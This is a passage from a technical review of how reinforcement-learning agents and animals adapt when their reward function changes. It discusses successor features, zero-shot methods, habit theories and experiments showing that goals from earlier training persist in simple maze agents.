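In the apple-and-bell task, φmax is 1 and the weights change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. With only the apple policy stored, the theorem's bound on the loss is 28, although no policy can earn more than 0.9. Once the agent also stores the bell policy, the distance and the bound are both 0.

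The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only if the agent has already solved a very similar task. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 here, the agent needs a stored policy whose weights are within 0.005 of the new ones. A square grid that covers every pair of weights between 0 and 1 this closely would need about 20,000 policies. The apple policy and the bell policy are actually enough for every pair, so this agent needs far fewer policies than the bound implies.

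### Results with a library of policies

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated space of four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room and could pick up 12 objects of three classes on the way. Every 20,000 moves, the researchers drew a new reward for each class between −1 and 1, which could turn an object worth collecting into one worth avoiding. At each change, the agent stored its current successor features and began a new set. This continued for 250 tasks.

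The successor-feature agents collected on average more than twice as much reward as an agent that reused its old policies in a different way, and that agent collected about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. Some of the successor-feature agents learned their features from data gathered in the first 20 tasks. They reached good performance sooner than the agent that had exact features, perhaps because the learned features were active in more places and gave the agent more to learn from.

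The agents kept learning throughout each task and estimated the new weights from the rewards they received, so this was not a test of immediate redirection. Because the Q-learning agent started every task with small random values, the comparison also doesn't measure how much harm stale values would have done.

A second experiment was more like engineers giving an agent a new reward function. A simulated arm with two joints had to reach one of 12 targets, but it trained on only four of them. Each feature measured how close the arm's tip was to one target, and the weights determined which target earned reward. The arm quickly became nearly optimal on the target it was practising. It also improved on the eight targets it never practised, although it had no policies trained for them.

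For those eight targets, the agent received only the new weights. But the designers had included a feature for each of them from the start, so the agent already predicted how close each stored policy would bring the arm to them. Engineers can prepare an agent this way only if they know in advance what a later reward function might refer to.

### Results with a single set of predictions

Lehnert and colleagues gave their agent a single set of successor features rather than a library of them. The agent had to find a goal on a 10-by-10 grid, where 5 per cent of moves slipped sideways. They compared it with an agent that learned action values directly. Both agents could represent the correct values exactly, so any failure came from learning. While the goal stayed in one place, the successor-feature agent learned more slowly, because it also had to learn where the reward was.

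In the first test of transfer, the start and the goal moved by one cell every 400 episodes. After each change, the successor-feature agent reset its weights to zero and relearned them. Its performance dropped much less than the other agent's. Keeping its successor features through the change also worked much better than erasing everything, which is consistent with the best route changing only slightly.

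In the next test, the goal moved to a different corner every 100 episodes, and the agent always started in the opposite corner. The shortest route takes 18 moves. Over all episodes, the successor-feature agent averaged 34.5 moves and the other agent 99.5. After every change, both agents went back to moving entirely at random, then gradually reduced the random moves to about one in ten. Lehnert and colleagues think this return to exploration helped the successor-feature agent adjust.

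They then kept the share of random moves at 30 per cent and changed the goal every 400 episodes. The successor-feature agent learned a policy that reached the first goal and kept using it. When the goal moved, its episodes ran to the limit of 200 moves. When a goal similar to the first one appeared later, the agent solved the task easily with what it had learned at first.

Lehnert and colleagues blame the failure on the old successor features, which the agent could not adjust to the new goal. However, the agent had also kept its first estimate of the reward, so it may have failed partly because it never learned where the new goal was. Giving it the new reward weights would remove that second problem, but we cannot tell from this run how well the old successor features would then have worked. The agent also had no other stored policies to draw on, so its failure is not evidence against generalised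 policy improvement with a good library of policies.

### Rewards that the features cannot express

The calculation so far assumes that some choice of weights reproduces the new reward exactly, which means that the reward lies in the *span* of the features. Barreto and colleagues point out that any reward can be put in the span by making it one of the features. However, someone then has to think of that reward before training.

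If the new reward is not a weighted sum of the features, the agent can only use the closest fit. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, choose the weights that minimise the average squared error over the states in the agent's data. For a reward unrelated to every feature, these weights are close to zero, so the agent has little basis for choosing between actions.

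A poor fit can also send the agent to the wrong place. Suppose a corridor has positions from −5 to 5, the only feature is the position itself, and the new reward function pays 1 at position 2 and nothing elsewhere. If the data cover every position equally, the best weight is

w = 2 / (25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25) = 2/110 ≈ 0.018

The fitted reward is positive and keeps growing to the right, so the agent runs past position 2 and stops at the wall. Touati and colleagues found the same weakness in a two-dimensional maze. Successor features built on the agent's x and y coordinates could not solve tasks that required reaching a particular spot, although the coordinates describe every spot exactly.

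An agent can behave correctly even when its features fit the reward only approximately. Touati and colleagues describe a ring of n positions on which the agent can move either way. Two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle around the ring, are enough for it to reach any position by the shortest route. The true reward is given only at the goal, while the fitted reward is a smooth wave that peaks there, so moving towards higher fitted reward still takes the agent to the goal.

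By the same reasoning as in the second theorem, if the fitted reward is never off by more than δ, the error adds at most 2δ/(1 − γ) to the loss. In the corridor, the fitted reward at the goal is 0.036 instead of 1, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the bound is about 19 and guarantees very little. But engineers who have written the new reward function can measure the error on stored data before the agent acts. If it is large, they can add the missing feature and have the agent learn predictions for it, using old records if these contain the relevant information.

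### Learning a policy for every reward in advance

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two limits of successor features. The chosen features may miss something important, and quickly evaluating old policies doesn't directly produce the best policy for a new reward. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* tries to overcome both limits. The agent first trains without a task, then has to produce a good policy as soon as it receives a reward function, using only simple calculations and no planning or further learning.

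*Universal successor features* address the second limit by taking the weights as an input. They have the form ψ(s,a,z), where z is a list of weights, and policy πz picks the action with the highest ψ(s,a,z)·z. During training, the agent draws many values of z and learns the predictions for each policy πz. In the apple-and-bell task, some draws would favour bells, so the agent would learn to fetch the bell before the task rewarded it. After the swap, the agent fits weights to the new reward and uses them as z. If training leaves no errors, the resulting policy is optimal for any reward in the span.

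The agent still has to learn, but it does so before the reward function changes. Someone also has to update z when the change happens, just as they would have to update the goal description g in a goal-conditioned policy.

*Forward-backward representations* deal with the first limit by learning the features too. The agent learns two functions, F and B, whose product F(s,a,z)·B(s′) estimates how much policy πz will visit state s′ after action a, relative to how common s′ is in the data. To process a new reward function, the agent multiplies the reward in each recorded state by B for that state and averages the results:

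z = E[ r(s)B(s) ]

The value of an action is then F(s,a,z)·z. Nobody has to list features beforehand, but if F and B are lists of d numbers, the method can still be exact only for a d-dimensional family of rewards.

Touati and colleagues compared this method with ten versions of successor features that each chose φ differently. They used 13 tasks, including steering through a maze and making two- or four-legged simulated bodies walk, run, jump or flip. The agents first learned, without rewards, from three sets of recorded exploration. In most tasks, they then inferred the goal from 10,000 sample rewards. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard algorithm, TD3, directly on each task's rewards using the same recordings.

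| Method | Score as a percentage of the directly trained agent's |
|---|---|
| Forward-backward, average | 81 |
| Forward-backward, best set of recordings | 85 |
| Successor features with Laplacian features, average | 74 |
| Successor features with Laplacian features, best set of recordings | 78 |

Laplacian features vary slowly along the agent's typical movements, like the sine and cosine on the ring. The other nine methods of choosing features gave uneven results. The agent could act on a new reward without relearning, but it scored about a fifth lower than an agent trained directly on that reward.

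The percentages are relative to what was achievable with the recordings. On the four-legged body, one set of recordings was so poor that direct training did badly too, and a high percentage there would still mean a low score. The environments were also fairly small and contained no randomness.

### Can one network serve all rewards?

Touati and colleagues proved that forward-backward representations give the best policy for any reward if the approximation is exact. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that, in a finite environment, this requires the lists F and B to be at least as long as the number of state-action pairs. A warehouse with 1,000 positions and four actions would need lists of 4,000 numbers, while Touati and colleagues used lists of 50 or 100 for their much larger environments. With shorter lists, there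 are always some rewards for which the predicted values can be wrong by any amount, however large the neural network is.

The policies depend on F, and F has to predict what those policies will do, so during training each keeps changing the target for the other. The usual proof that temporal-difference learning converges does not apply here, although Zheng and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the method fails to converge.

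One experiment used an environment with only three states and three actions, where the correct answers could be calculated. After 100,000 training steps, the predictions and the policies still contained errors. In a task that never ends, multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding a constant should change the values by corresponding amounts, but the learned values changed by slightly wrong amounts.

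Zheng and colleagues therefore simplified the method. *One-step forward-backward* learns what follows each action under a single fixed policy, the one that produced the recordings, and then picks the best action for the new reward. On the three-state environment, its errors fell below one ten-millionth. It is somewhat less general than the original method because it assumes that the recorded behaviour will continue after the first action.

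In the apple-and-bell task, the simplified method goes left only if the recorded agent took the bell on more than 30 per cent of its visits to the room. At exactly 30 per cent, going left is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the same as going right. Varied recordings can therefore partly replace a library of policies. If the recorded agent always took the apple, the method would repeat the old mistake of going right. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may fall short when the best policy is several rounds of improvement away.

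Across ten groups of simulated tasks, the simplified method scored 24 per cent higher on average than the original. Its score rose from 246 to 645 on the four-legged body but fell from 400 to 379 on the two-legged walker, where another zero-shot method reached 619. On a task of moving a cube, the two versions scored 2 and 3, against 30 for the best method. All the agents compared were zero-shot methods, so we can't tell from these results whether the gap to direct training has narrowed since 2022.

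### From test environments to humanoid bodies

Researchers now call large agents of this kind *behavioural foundation models*. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines them as agents that train on data without rewards and can then immediately output a nearly optimal policy for a broad family of reward functions.

Meta Motivo, a model from Meta that controls a simulated humanoid, can imitate a motion, reach a pose or follow a new reward function without further training. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) report that ordinary forward-backward training tends to collapse to a few policies when its lists of numbers are short and its data cover too little, so they combined it with recordings of human movement. They describe the model's performance as competitive with that of methods trained for each task, and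 better than that of other unsupervised agents and agents that plan with a world model.

The human recordings bring in a second influence on behaviour. During training, the policy maximises a sum of two terms:

F(s,a,z)·z + αQ(s,a,z)

The first term is the predicted value for the reward that z describes. The second comes from a separate critic that scores how closely the movement resembles the recordings, and α sets how much it counts. New weights change which policy the model selects, but every policy it can select was trained under both terms. If engineers wanted the humanoid to move in a way that no recorded person did, the second term would have trained it away from that movement, and replacing the reward function would not remove that influence.

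*BFM-Zero* (2025) uses the same method for humanoid control, with training in a simulator. Its model can respond to a new reward immediately, and when the first policy is close but not good enough, it can adapt quickly with a few more trials. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) also lists fast fine-tuning with a small amount of new experience as an established use of these models.

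*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains features by predicting a compressed version of the next state. On its own, this training makes the features of different states increasingly similar, which leads to poor zero-shot performance. Adding a penalty that keeps the features distinct made the method competitive with more complicated ones. This loss of distinctness may explain why similar features performed unevenly in the 2022 comparison.

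*Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a newer method, *proto successor measures*, relaxes the requirement that rewards be linear in the features but needs a fixed collection of distinct policies.

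## Does a habit store a value, a bare tendency, or a prediction of outcomes?

A rat that keeps pressing for food it refuses to eat has learned something that doesn't respond to the food's new worth, but the devaluation test doesn't show what. The rat may have stored an outdated value for pressing, only a tendency to press, or a series of movements that it performs as a unit. Some researchers have also proposed that people and animals store predictions much like successor features, which fail more selectively.

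The repair needed after a reward swap depends on what a habit stores. Correcting the critic removes a habit that is a stored value, but if the habit is a bare tendency, the agent could act as before even with a correct critic.

### A stored value, and when it takes control

Daw and colleagues proposed that habits are cached values. On their account, the brain estimates each action's value both by looking up its cached value and by searching ahead through a world model, and acts on whichever estimate is more certain.

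The planner's estimates are more certain early in training, because one new fact about the task immediately affects every value it computes, while cached values change one state at a time. But each further step of planning adds some error, and looking up a stored value doesn't. Neither estimate becomes completely certain, because the world may change and old experience gradually counts for less.

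An example with invented numbers shows how control could pass between the planner and the cached values. Suppose that after long training every cached value has an uncertainty of 12, while the planner's uncertainty is 8 plus 3 for each step it looks ahead. A rat that has just heard a pellet drop is one step from eating it, so the planner's uncertainty about entering the food tray is 11. That is below 12, so the rat plans. Pressing the lever is two steps from eating, which raises the planner's uncertainty to 14, so the rat uses the cached value.

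This fits several findings on rats. Lever pressing becomes habitual with practice, while entering the food tray can remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. When two levers earn two different foods, the rat gets less experience with each, which harms the cached values more than the planner, so the rat stays goal-directed. The evidence on the food tray is the weakest of these. Daw and colleagues note that the effect in the experiment they use was significant only when data from several groups of rats were combined, and that few other studies report on it.

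In this theory, control depends on how certain each estimate is, which can differ from how accurate it is. When a rat learns to dislike its pellets while away from the lever, the cached value of pressing becomes wrong but no less certain, so it continues to control behaviour. The same would happen in an artificial agent built this way. Engineers could avoid this by raising the uncertainty of every cached value when they swap the reward function, so that the planner would control behaviour until the values had been relearned.

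### Repetition without reward

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, reject the idea that a habit contains a value. In their model, an action becomes habitual because the animal has often performed it in that situation, whatever came of it. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same learning rule, which in its simplest form is

H(a) ← H(a) + α[ x − H(a) ]

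H(a) is the strength of the habit of taking action a, α is a learning rate, and x is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for the others. The rule has the same form as the temporal-difference update but has no reward term.

With a learning rate of 0.01, a habit that starts at zero reaches a strength of 0.63 after 100 repetitions and 0.99 after 500. If the agent then takes only a different action, the old habit stays stronger than the new one for 68 more trials.

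The agent may not switch at all. Suppose it scores each action by giving value a weight of 0.6 and habit strength a weight of 0.4. Action A used to be rewarded and has a habit strength of 1, while B has a habit strength of 0. After the reward function is replaced, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.5, and the critic estimates both values correctly. A still scores 0.4 and B scores 0.3, so an agent that always takes the higher-scoring action continues with A, and each repetition keeps the habit at full strength. The agent would choose B only if the weight on value were more than two-thirds.

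Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, simulated a similar reversal. Action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, and after 1,000 trials the two swapped. The goal-directed part of the agent soon learned that B was better. The habit part began to favour B only much later, once the agent was already choosing it consistently. The agent recovered because the model gives the goal-directed part more weight when the agent gets less reward than that part could have obtained.

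*The Brown Daily Herald's Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explains the practical difference between the value and repetition accounts of habit. If habits rested mainly on value, relearning an outcome's value should be enough to change them. On the repetition account, a corrected value affects the habit only indirectly, by getting the animal to do something else often enough.

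The two accounts also differ on unrewarded practice. If a rat were induced to press a lever a thousand times without food, a cached value for pressing would fall towards zero, while a repetition habit would grow stronger. Actions chosen by the goal-directed part also strengthen the habit, so a rat that presses every day for good reasons develops a tendency to press even when those reasons are gone.

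The actor in an actor-critic agent falls between a stored value and a bare tendency. It may hold only tendencies, but a corrected critic can reshape them, whereas a repetition habit has no connection to the critic that would allow this.

Miller and colleagues point out that damage to different brain areas can disrupt habits and goal-directed actions quite separately. Yet most studies that look for model-free and model-based learning find both in largely overlapping areas, mainly those that goal-directed behaviour depends on. Miller and colleagues therefore conclude that both kinds of learning belong to the goal-directed system and that habits are something else. Their model also reproduces the effects of long training and of reward schedules, as well as people's tendency to repeat their last choice whether or not it was rewarded. But reproducing known results in a simulation is weaker evidence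 than predicting new ones, and the cached-value theory explains many of the same results.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* makes a related objection to the cached-value theory. Model-free learning describes well how a dog that gets a treat whenever it obeys comes to obey more often, but this learning is driven entirely by reward, while a habit is supposed to be independent of its outcome. The objection is right about how cached values and bare tendencies are learned. In a devaluation test, however, a cached value is just as unresponsive as a bare tendency until the animal experiences the outcome again.

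Habits can also stop an agent from noticing that the reward has changed. Miller and colleagues describe a simulation in which an agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of the two upper arms. A coloured cue at the bottom shows which arm, so at first the agent goes down to check it. The reward stays on the same side, and from the eighteenth trial the agent skips the cue and goes straight to that arm. By then it has built up a record of its own movements, which it can follow without any estimate of value. If the reward moved, the agent would no longer be visiting the cue that could reveal the change.

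### Do people who rely on model-free learning form more habits?

If habits are cached values, people who learn mostly in a model-free way should respond less to devaluation. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 90 people online. Participants alternated between two games, one for gold coins and one for silver, with each coin worth 25 cents. On every trial they paid 1 cent to choose between two patterns. Each pattern led to its own "coin box" 70 per cent of the time and to the other box 30 per cent of the time. Each box's chance of containing a coin drifted slowly.

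The rare crossings show how someone learns. Suppose a player picks the first pattern, ends up at the second pattern's box by chance, and finds a coin. A purely model-free learner becomes more likely to pick the first pattern again, because a reward followed that choice. A model-based learner becomes more likely to pick the second pattern, because it usually leads to that box.

After 200 trials, the researchers told each participant that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour would add nothing to their pay. Participants then made ten test choices for each colour without seeing the results. A goal-directed participant should stop paying 1 cent for worthless coins.

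Players who cut back more on the worthless coins had shown more model-based learning beforehand (p = 0.003). The coefficient for the marker of model-based learning was 0.08 for an average player, 0.18 for a player one standard deviation more sensitive to devaluation, and −0.02, or practically zero, for a player one standard deviation less sensitive.

The corresponding measure of model-free learning was unrelated to devaluation (coefficient −0.003, p = 0.945). This is some evidence against the view that habits are cached values, because a stronger tendency to learn that way should have produced stronger habits. The result would also fit the view that habits come from repetition and planning only suppresses them, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of repetition. Gillan and colleagues point out that devaluation tests in general cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed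 control. People who paid less attention throughout might also have scored low on both measures, although the researchers controlled for how often each person had failed a test of the instructions.

### Movements that run as one unit

Dezfouli and Balleine, in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, question the assumption that habits and goals compete to control each action. In the arrangement they call flat, a separate mechanism decides between a model-free system and a planner. In the hierarchical alternative, the planner controls behaviour by choosing among single actions and ready-made sequences of actions. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, argue that goal-directed action needs such sequences to cope with real life, although using them is less flexible than deliberating over every step.

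On this account, an agent adjusts quickly to some reward swaps and fails to adjust to others. Suppose the warehouse robot has two practised sequences, "turn left, drive to the rack, take a parcel" and "turn right, dock". If the engineers swap the rewards for parcels and docking, the robot can compare the two sequences under the new rewards and choose docking at once. If they instead reward scanning a parcel and leaving it on the rack, a robot that considers only whole sequences won't find the new best behaviour, even with a correct world model and the correct reward function, because neither sequence includes scanning. It would have to stop partway through the first sequence, at the rack, and reconsider the next step. A swap made while a sequence is running would also have no effect until the sequence ends.

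If an animal runs two actions as one unit, it should change both or neither. In rats that pulled a chain and then pressed a lever for sugar, illness reduced the lever pressing but not the chain pulling, so those rats were evidently not treating the pair as a unit. Action sequences may explain some habits, but not all.

Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, combined sequences with repetition. Over two days, 60 people pressed one of four keys to match the position of a target on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. In half the blocks, the targets followed a hidden sequence of 12 positions, which each person went through about 280 times. Correct presses earned a point 80 per cent of the time at two of the positions and 20 per cent of the time at the other two, and participants knew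 which two were better.

On about one trial in seven, two targets appeared and participants could choose between them. The next key in the sequence was sometimes the better-paying option and sometimes the worse one. The researchers measured the strength of a habit as the proportion of times a participant had followed a given pair of keys with a particular third key. If someone had pressed the pair 100 times and followed it with that key 90 times, the habit's strength was 0.9.

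Models in which habit strength grew with repetition explained people's choices better than models in which it was constant. Participants also relied more on the habit when it favoured the better key and suppressed it when it favoured the worse one. So people can selectively suppress a habit within a fraction of a second, at least when they know the goal in advance.

The experiment doesn't rule out stored values altogether. During ordinary trials, only the next key in the sequence could earn a point, so a value stored separately for each place in the sequence would also favour the practised key. The value-only models that Wagner and colleagues compared kept just one value for each screen position. The payoffs also stayed the same throughout, so the study measured a conflict between practice and reward, not the response to a new reward function. But *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition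 bias in a sequential decision-making task* also found that repeating an action reduced the influence of goal-directed control, in a task where the bias towards repetition did not depend directly on past rewards.

### Predictions of what comes next

An agent that stores a successor representation, which predicts how often it will visit each later state, should pass an ordinary devaluation test. Successor representations are therefore a poor explanation for rats that keep pressing a lever for food they dislike, but they predict other failures that a devaluation test would not detect.

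Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, explain why the successor representation appeals to neuroscientists. Dopamine seems to carry the prediction errors of temporal-difference learning, but it also appears to be involved in flexible behaviour, which a planner could produce without such errors. A successor representation uses these errors and still supports some flexibility. However, it adapts less well when actions start to lead somewhere different. If someone blocks a passage, the agent may learn this at the passage itself but still predict, from further back, that it will get through.

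Momennejad and colleagues tested these predictions on people in 2017. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) describe the design in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*. Participants first saw two series of three pictures, numbered here 1–3–5 and 2–4–6, each ending in a different reward (for example, 10 and 1). They then saw only the last two pictures of each series, with either the rewards swapped or the final pictures swapped (so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5). Finally, they chose between pictures 1 and 2 as starting points.

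The right choice is now 2 in both cases. A person with cached values for the two starting points would still choose 1, because those values haven't changed. A planner would follow the new links or rewards and choose 2 both times. A person with a successor representation would choose 2 after the rewards changed but 1 after the links changed, because the stored prediction for picture 1 would still include picture 5, with its reward of 10.

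People did well above chance after both changes, though not perfectly, and did slightly better when the rewards had changed. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people mix planning with a successor representation. Russek and colleagues describe another way people could partly succeed, in which the brain gradually corrects its predictions by replaying remembered moves between trials. Giallanza and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a neural network that retrieves memories of single episodes and keeps track of context, so the pattern doesn't prove that people store a successor representation.

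Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and stricter test in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*. Their first group was 130 light drinkers, who searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash. The apartment had ten states and four routes through it. Participants learned which route paid best over 24 trips from the start. They then made nine trips that began halfway along, where they could discover a change. In the test, they chose a route from the start five times without seeing what it earned.

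Four kinds of change, each in its own environment, made a different route best. *Reward revaluation* placed a new high reward where there had been a small one, and *goal-state revaluation* placed it at an empty spot on the way to a small one, so in both cases people already had some reason to use the route. *Policy revaluation* placed the new reward somewhere people had had no reason to visit. *Transition revaluation* changed the links between states and left the rewards where they were.

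| Change | Cached value | Successor representation | World model | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reward where there was a small one | Fails | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusted |
| New reward on the way to a small one | Fails | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusted |
| New reward in a place with no reason to visit | Fails | Fails | Adjusts | Adjusted |
| New links between states | Fails | Fails | Adjusts | Failed |

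The odds of changing route were about 1,190 times as high in reward revaluation as in transition revaluation. For a single participant, that would correspond to success rates of roughly 97 and 3 per cent. After the links changed, people switched no more often than in a control condition where they had no reason to switch (p = 0.855).

None of the three standard accounts predicts this pattern. Under the successor representation, people should have failed in the third row, because their old policy hardly ever took them to the new reward. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may store what would follow if they moved *at random*, perhaps learned from the first four trips, when the task made them try every route.

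Such predictions would have helped in the task with the apple and the bell. If the agent assumes it will take either object with equal probability, it predicts 0.45 apples and 0.45 bells from going left. When bells become the only reward, going left is worth 0.45 and going right is worth 0.27, so the agent goes left and then takes the bell. The method works less well when good outcomes are mixed in with many poor ones. With ten objects in the room, the prediction for the bell would fall to 0.09 and the agent would go right.

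A planner that learns quickly about rewards and slowly about links would produce much the same pattern. Musial and colleagues prefer an explanation that combines a form of random-movement prediction with some model-free learning, which fitted the choices best. People also answered faster after the links changed (529 milliseconds on average) than after the rewards changed (576), although a planner would have had just as much to work out in both cases. But the researchers arrived at these explanations after seeing the data, and they say they cannot tell from the results which of the two is right.

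The remaining 390 participants were heavy drinkers tested in the same apartment, and light and heavy drinkers tested in a virtual bar. Heavy drinkers used the predictions as much as light drinkers did. In the bar, both groups seemed to rely less on the predictions and more on cached values. This suggests the same person may respond to a change of reward in one setting and miss it in another. However, the rewards in the bar were glasses of a favourite drink instead of cash, so the type of reward changed along with the setting.

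*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* offers a less flexible variant, which stores predictions only for states that have mattered before and then stops updating them. A drinker might predict visits to the bar from the office but not visits to anywhere else. The drinker could respond if the bar became less rewarding, but if a new reward appeared elsewhere, they would have no stored prediction to multiply it by. Musial and colleagues looked for this weakness at previously empty spots and did not find it in their first group.

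What an animal has practised should also affect its predictions. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Sutherland and Linggard in which rats had to find a hidden platform in a pool. Rats that had previously spent time on a platform in the wrong place took longer at first to find the right one than rats new to the pool, but quickly overtook them after learning where it was. In the paper's simulations, exploration that ended at the future goal helped later learning more than random or misdirected exploration did. Experience under an old goal can therefore slow an animal at first but still leave it with useful knowledge of the place.

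### A need the rat has never felt

The clearest case of an animal following a new reward at once comes from experiments on salt appetite. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes how rats learned that one lever went with a pleasant sugar solution and another with extremely salty water, which repelled them. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimics sodium deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before tasting salt in that state.

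A single cached value cannot explain why the rats approached the salt lever. If the lever had a stored value of −0.9, it would keep that value until the rat tasted the salt and found it good, so the rat would have no reason to go near it. A bare tendency cannot explain it either, because the rats had no practice at approaching that lever. A planner or a successor representation could produce this behaviour. But Millidge and colleagues point out that fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their bodily needs, and propose a simpler mechanism.

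In their model, the animal learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt. Each has its own prediction error, and the animal combines the values according to its current needs:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

Here V₁ is the expected discounted total of the first type of reward, and m₁ is a weight for how much the animal currently wants it. Suppose the salt lever has a value of 0.9 for salt and 0 for sugar, and the sugar lever has the reverse. Normally the rat's weights are −1 for salt and 1 for sugar, so the salt lever is worth −0.9 and the sugar lever 0.9. When the rat lacks sodium, its weight for salt might rise to 2. The salt lever is then worth 1.8, so the rat approaches it without relearning anything.

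These *reward bases* work like the warehouse robot's separate totals for parcels and dockings, and they also need far less storage than predictions of every state.

The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons respond more to some types of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues checked this in recordings from an earlier experiment, in which a monkey saw pictures that signalled different amounts of juice or banana. Some neurons responded most to the pictures for banana and others to those for juice. The data came from only 19 neurons in one monkey, and the researchers call the test preliminary.

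Other results are harder for the model to explain. When rats trained while not hungry were later made hungry, they pressed more for a food only if they had already eaten it while hungry. If hunger simply raised the weight on food, they should have pressed more at once. The results may differ because these rats had to perform an action to earn the food, while the salt-deprived rats approached a cue. Learned reactions to cues often follow the body's needs more directly than learned actions do. The model also needs finer categories than food and water to explain why rats may stop working for sugar pellets but not for grain.

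Reward bases also share two limits of successor features. The stored values assume the animal still behaves as it did when it learned them, and new weights cannot account for a type of reward that has no stored value.

### Which part would need changing

These accounts are compatible. An animal could have separate values for food and salt and also a habit of repeating actions, and the model that best fit Musial's participants was a mixture. The salt experiments show that some stored knowledge can be re-weighted immediately, but no experiment described here shows that the values behind lever pressing can be. If they can, a well-trained rat that keeps pressing for food it dislikes is more likely to be acting on a tendency than on a value.

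| If old behaviour comes from | After a reward swap, someone would need to |
|---|---|
| A cached value | Correct the critic, or give control to a planner |
| A repetition habit | Weaken the tendency itself, or have the agent perform the new action until it is the stronger habit |
| An action sequence | Break open the sequences that no longer lead to the best outcome, and correct any value stored for a whole sequence |
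| A successor representation | Supply the new reward weights, and relearn predictions that assume the old policy |
| Reward bases | Change the weights, and learn a new set of values if the type of reward is new |

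## Do old goals survive when training continues under the new reward?

An agent can earn almost the full score under a new reward function and still have preferences left over from the old one, because its score depends only on the situations it meets in training. If the warehouse robot learns to dock on a floor with no parcels, even a high score does not show what it will do when it next passes a loaded rack.

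In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents whose training continued under a new reward. The agents moved through small simulated mazes that each contained one object with a particular colour and shape. They gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move.

The researchers first trained 12 agents for 3 million steps, each on a different object. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of eight red or black objects. This produced 96 further agents, eight of which had the same goal in both stages. Rewards often fell at the switch but soon recovered.

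These training mazes contained only the current goal. For the test, Brown and Young put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, if either. They used 276 pairs of objects and ran 100 episodes for each pair.

The agents chose between pairs of objects consistently enough for every object to be given a rating, like a chess player's. Ratings based on three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The ratings also showed that old preferences survived retraining. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross.

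An odd choice in an unfamiliar maze need not come from an old goal, so the comparison with other agents is important. Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in whether the first goal had a given feature, and found the same persistence across the whole group. All the agents learned with PPO, which uses only fresh experience, so old rewards in a replay buffer cannot explain the persistence.

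To see how much the first stage mattered, Brown and Young tried to predict the agents' choices from their training. They added 190 agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. A model given only an agent's last goal correctly predicted the preferred object in 77.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 87.7 per cent for a model given the full history and 87.1 per cent for one given all the goals but not their order. For most choices, then, which goals an agent had trained on mattered more than which came last.

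### How a new goal can leave the old one in place

The model behind these predictions gives each object a value v and compares it with 0 for reaching nothing. If an object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). The value is

v = φ·Sw

Here φ marks the object's colour and shape, and w is a list of ten hidden numbers that change during training. The matrix S determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another.

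The model simulates training by changing w to make the current goal more attractive, until its value reaches a limit of 1/τ. The constant τ reflects how imperfectly the agents pursue their goals. Starting from w₀, training ends at

w = w₀ + [ (1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] Sᵀφ

The term 1/τ − φ·Sw₀ is the gap between the goal's present value and the limit. Training closes this gap by moving w in a direction determined by the current goal's features. If the old goal's features are unrelated to those, training doesn't lower the old goal's value.

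Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, none affects another, every value starts at 0 and the limit is 1.4. After training on a blue diamond, blue and diamond are worth 0.7 each. Training on a red cross then raises red and cross to 0.7 each and leaves blue and diamond unchanged, so the old and new goals are both worth 1.4.

The agent can even prefer the old goal to the new one if the two share a feature. Suppose the agent trains first on a red diamond, which makes red and diamond worth 0.7 each. When it then trains on a red cross, the cross starts at 0.7 because it is red, so training adds only another 0.7 to reach 1.4, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.05, cross at 0.35 and diamond at 0.7. The red diamond is now worth 1.75 and the red cross 1.4, so the agent prefers the red diamond.

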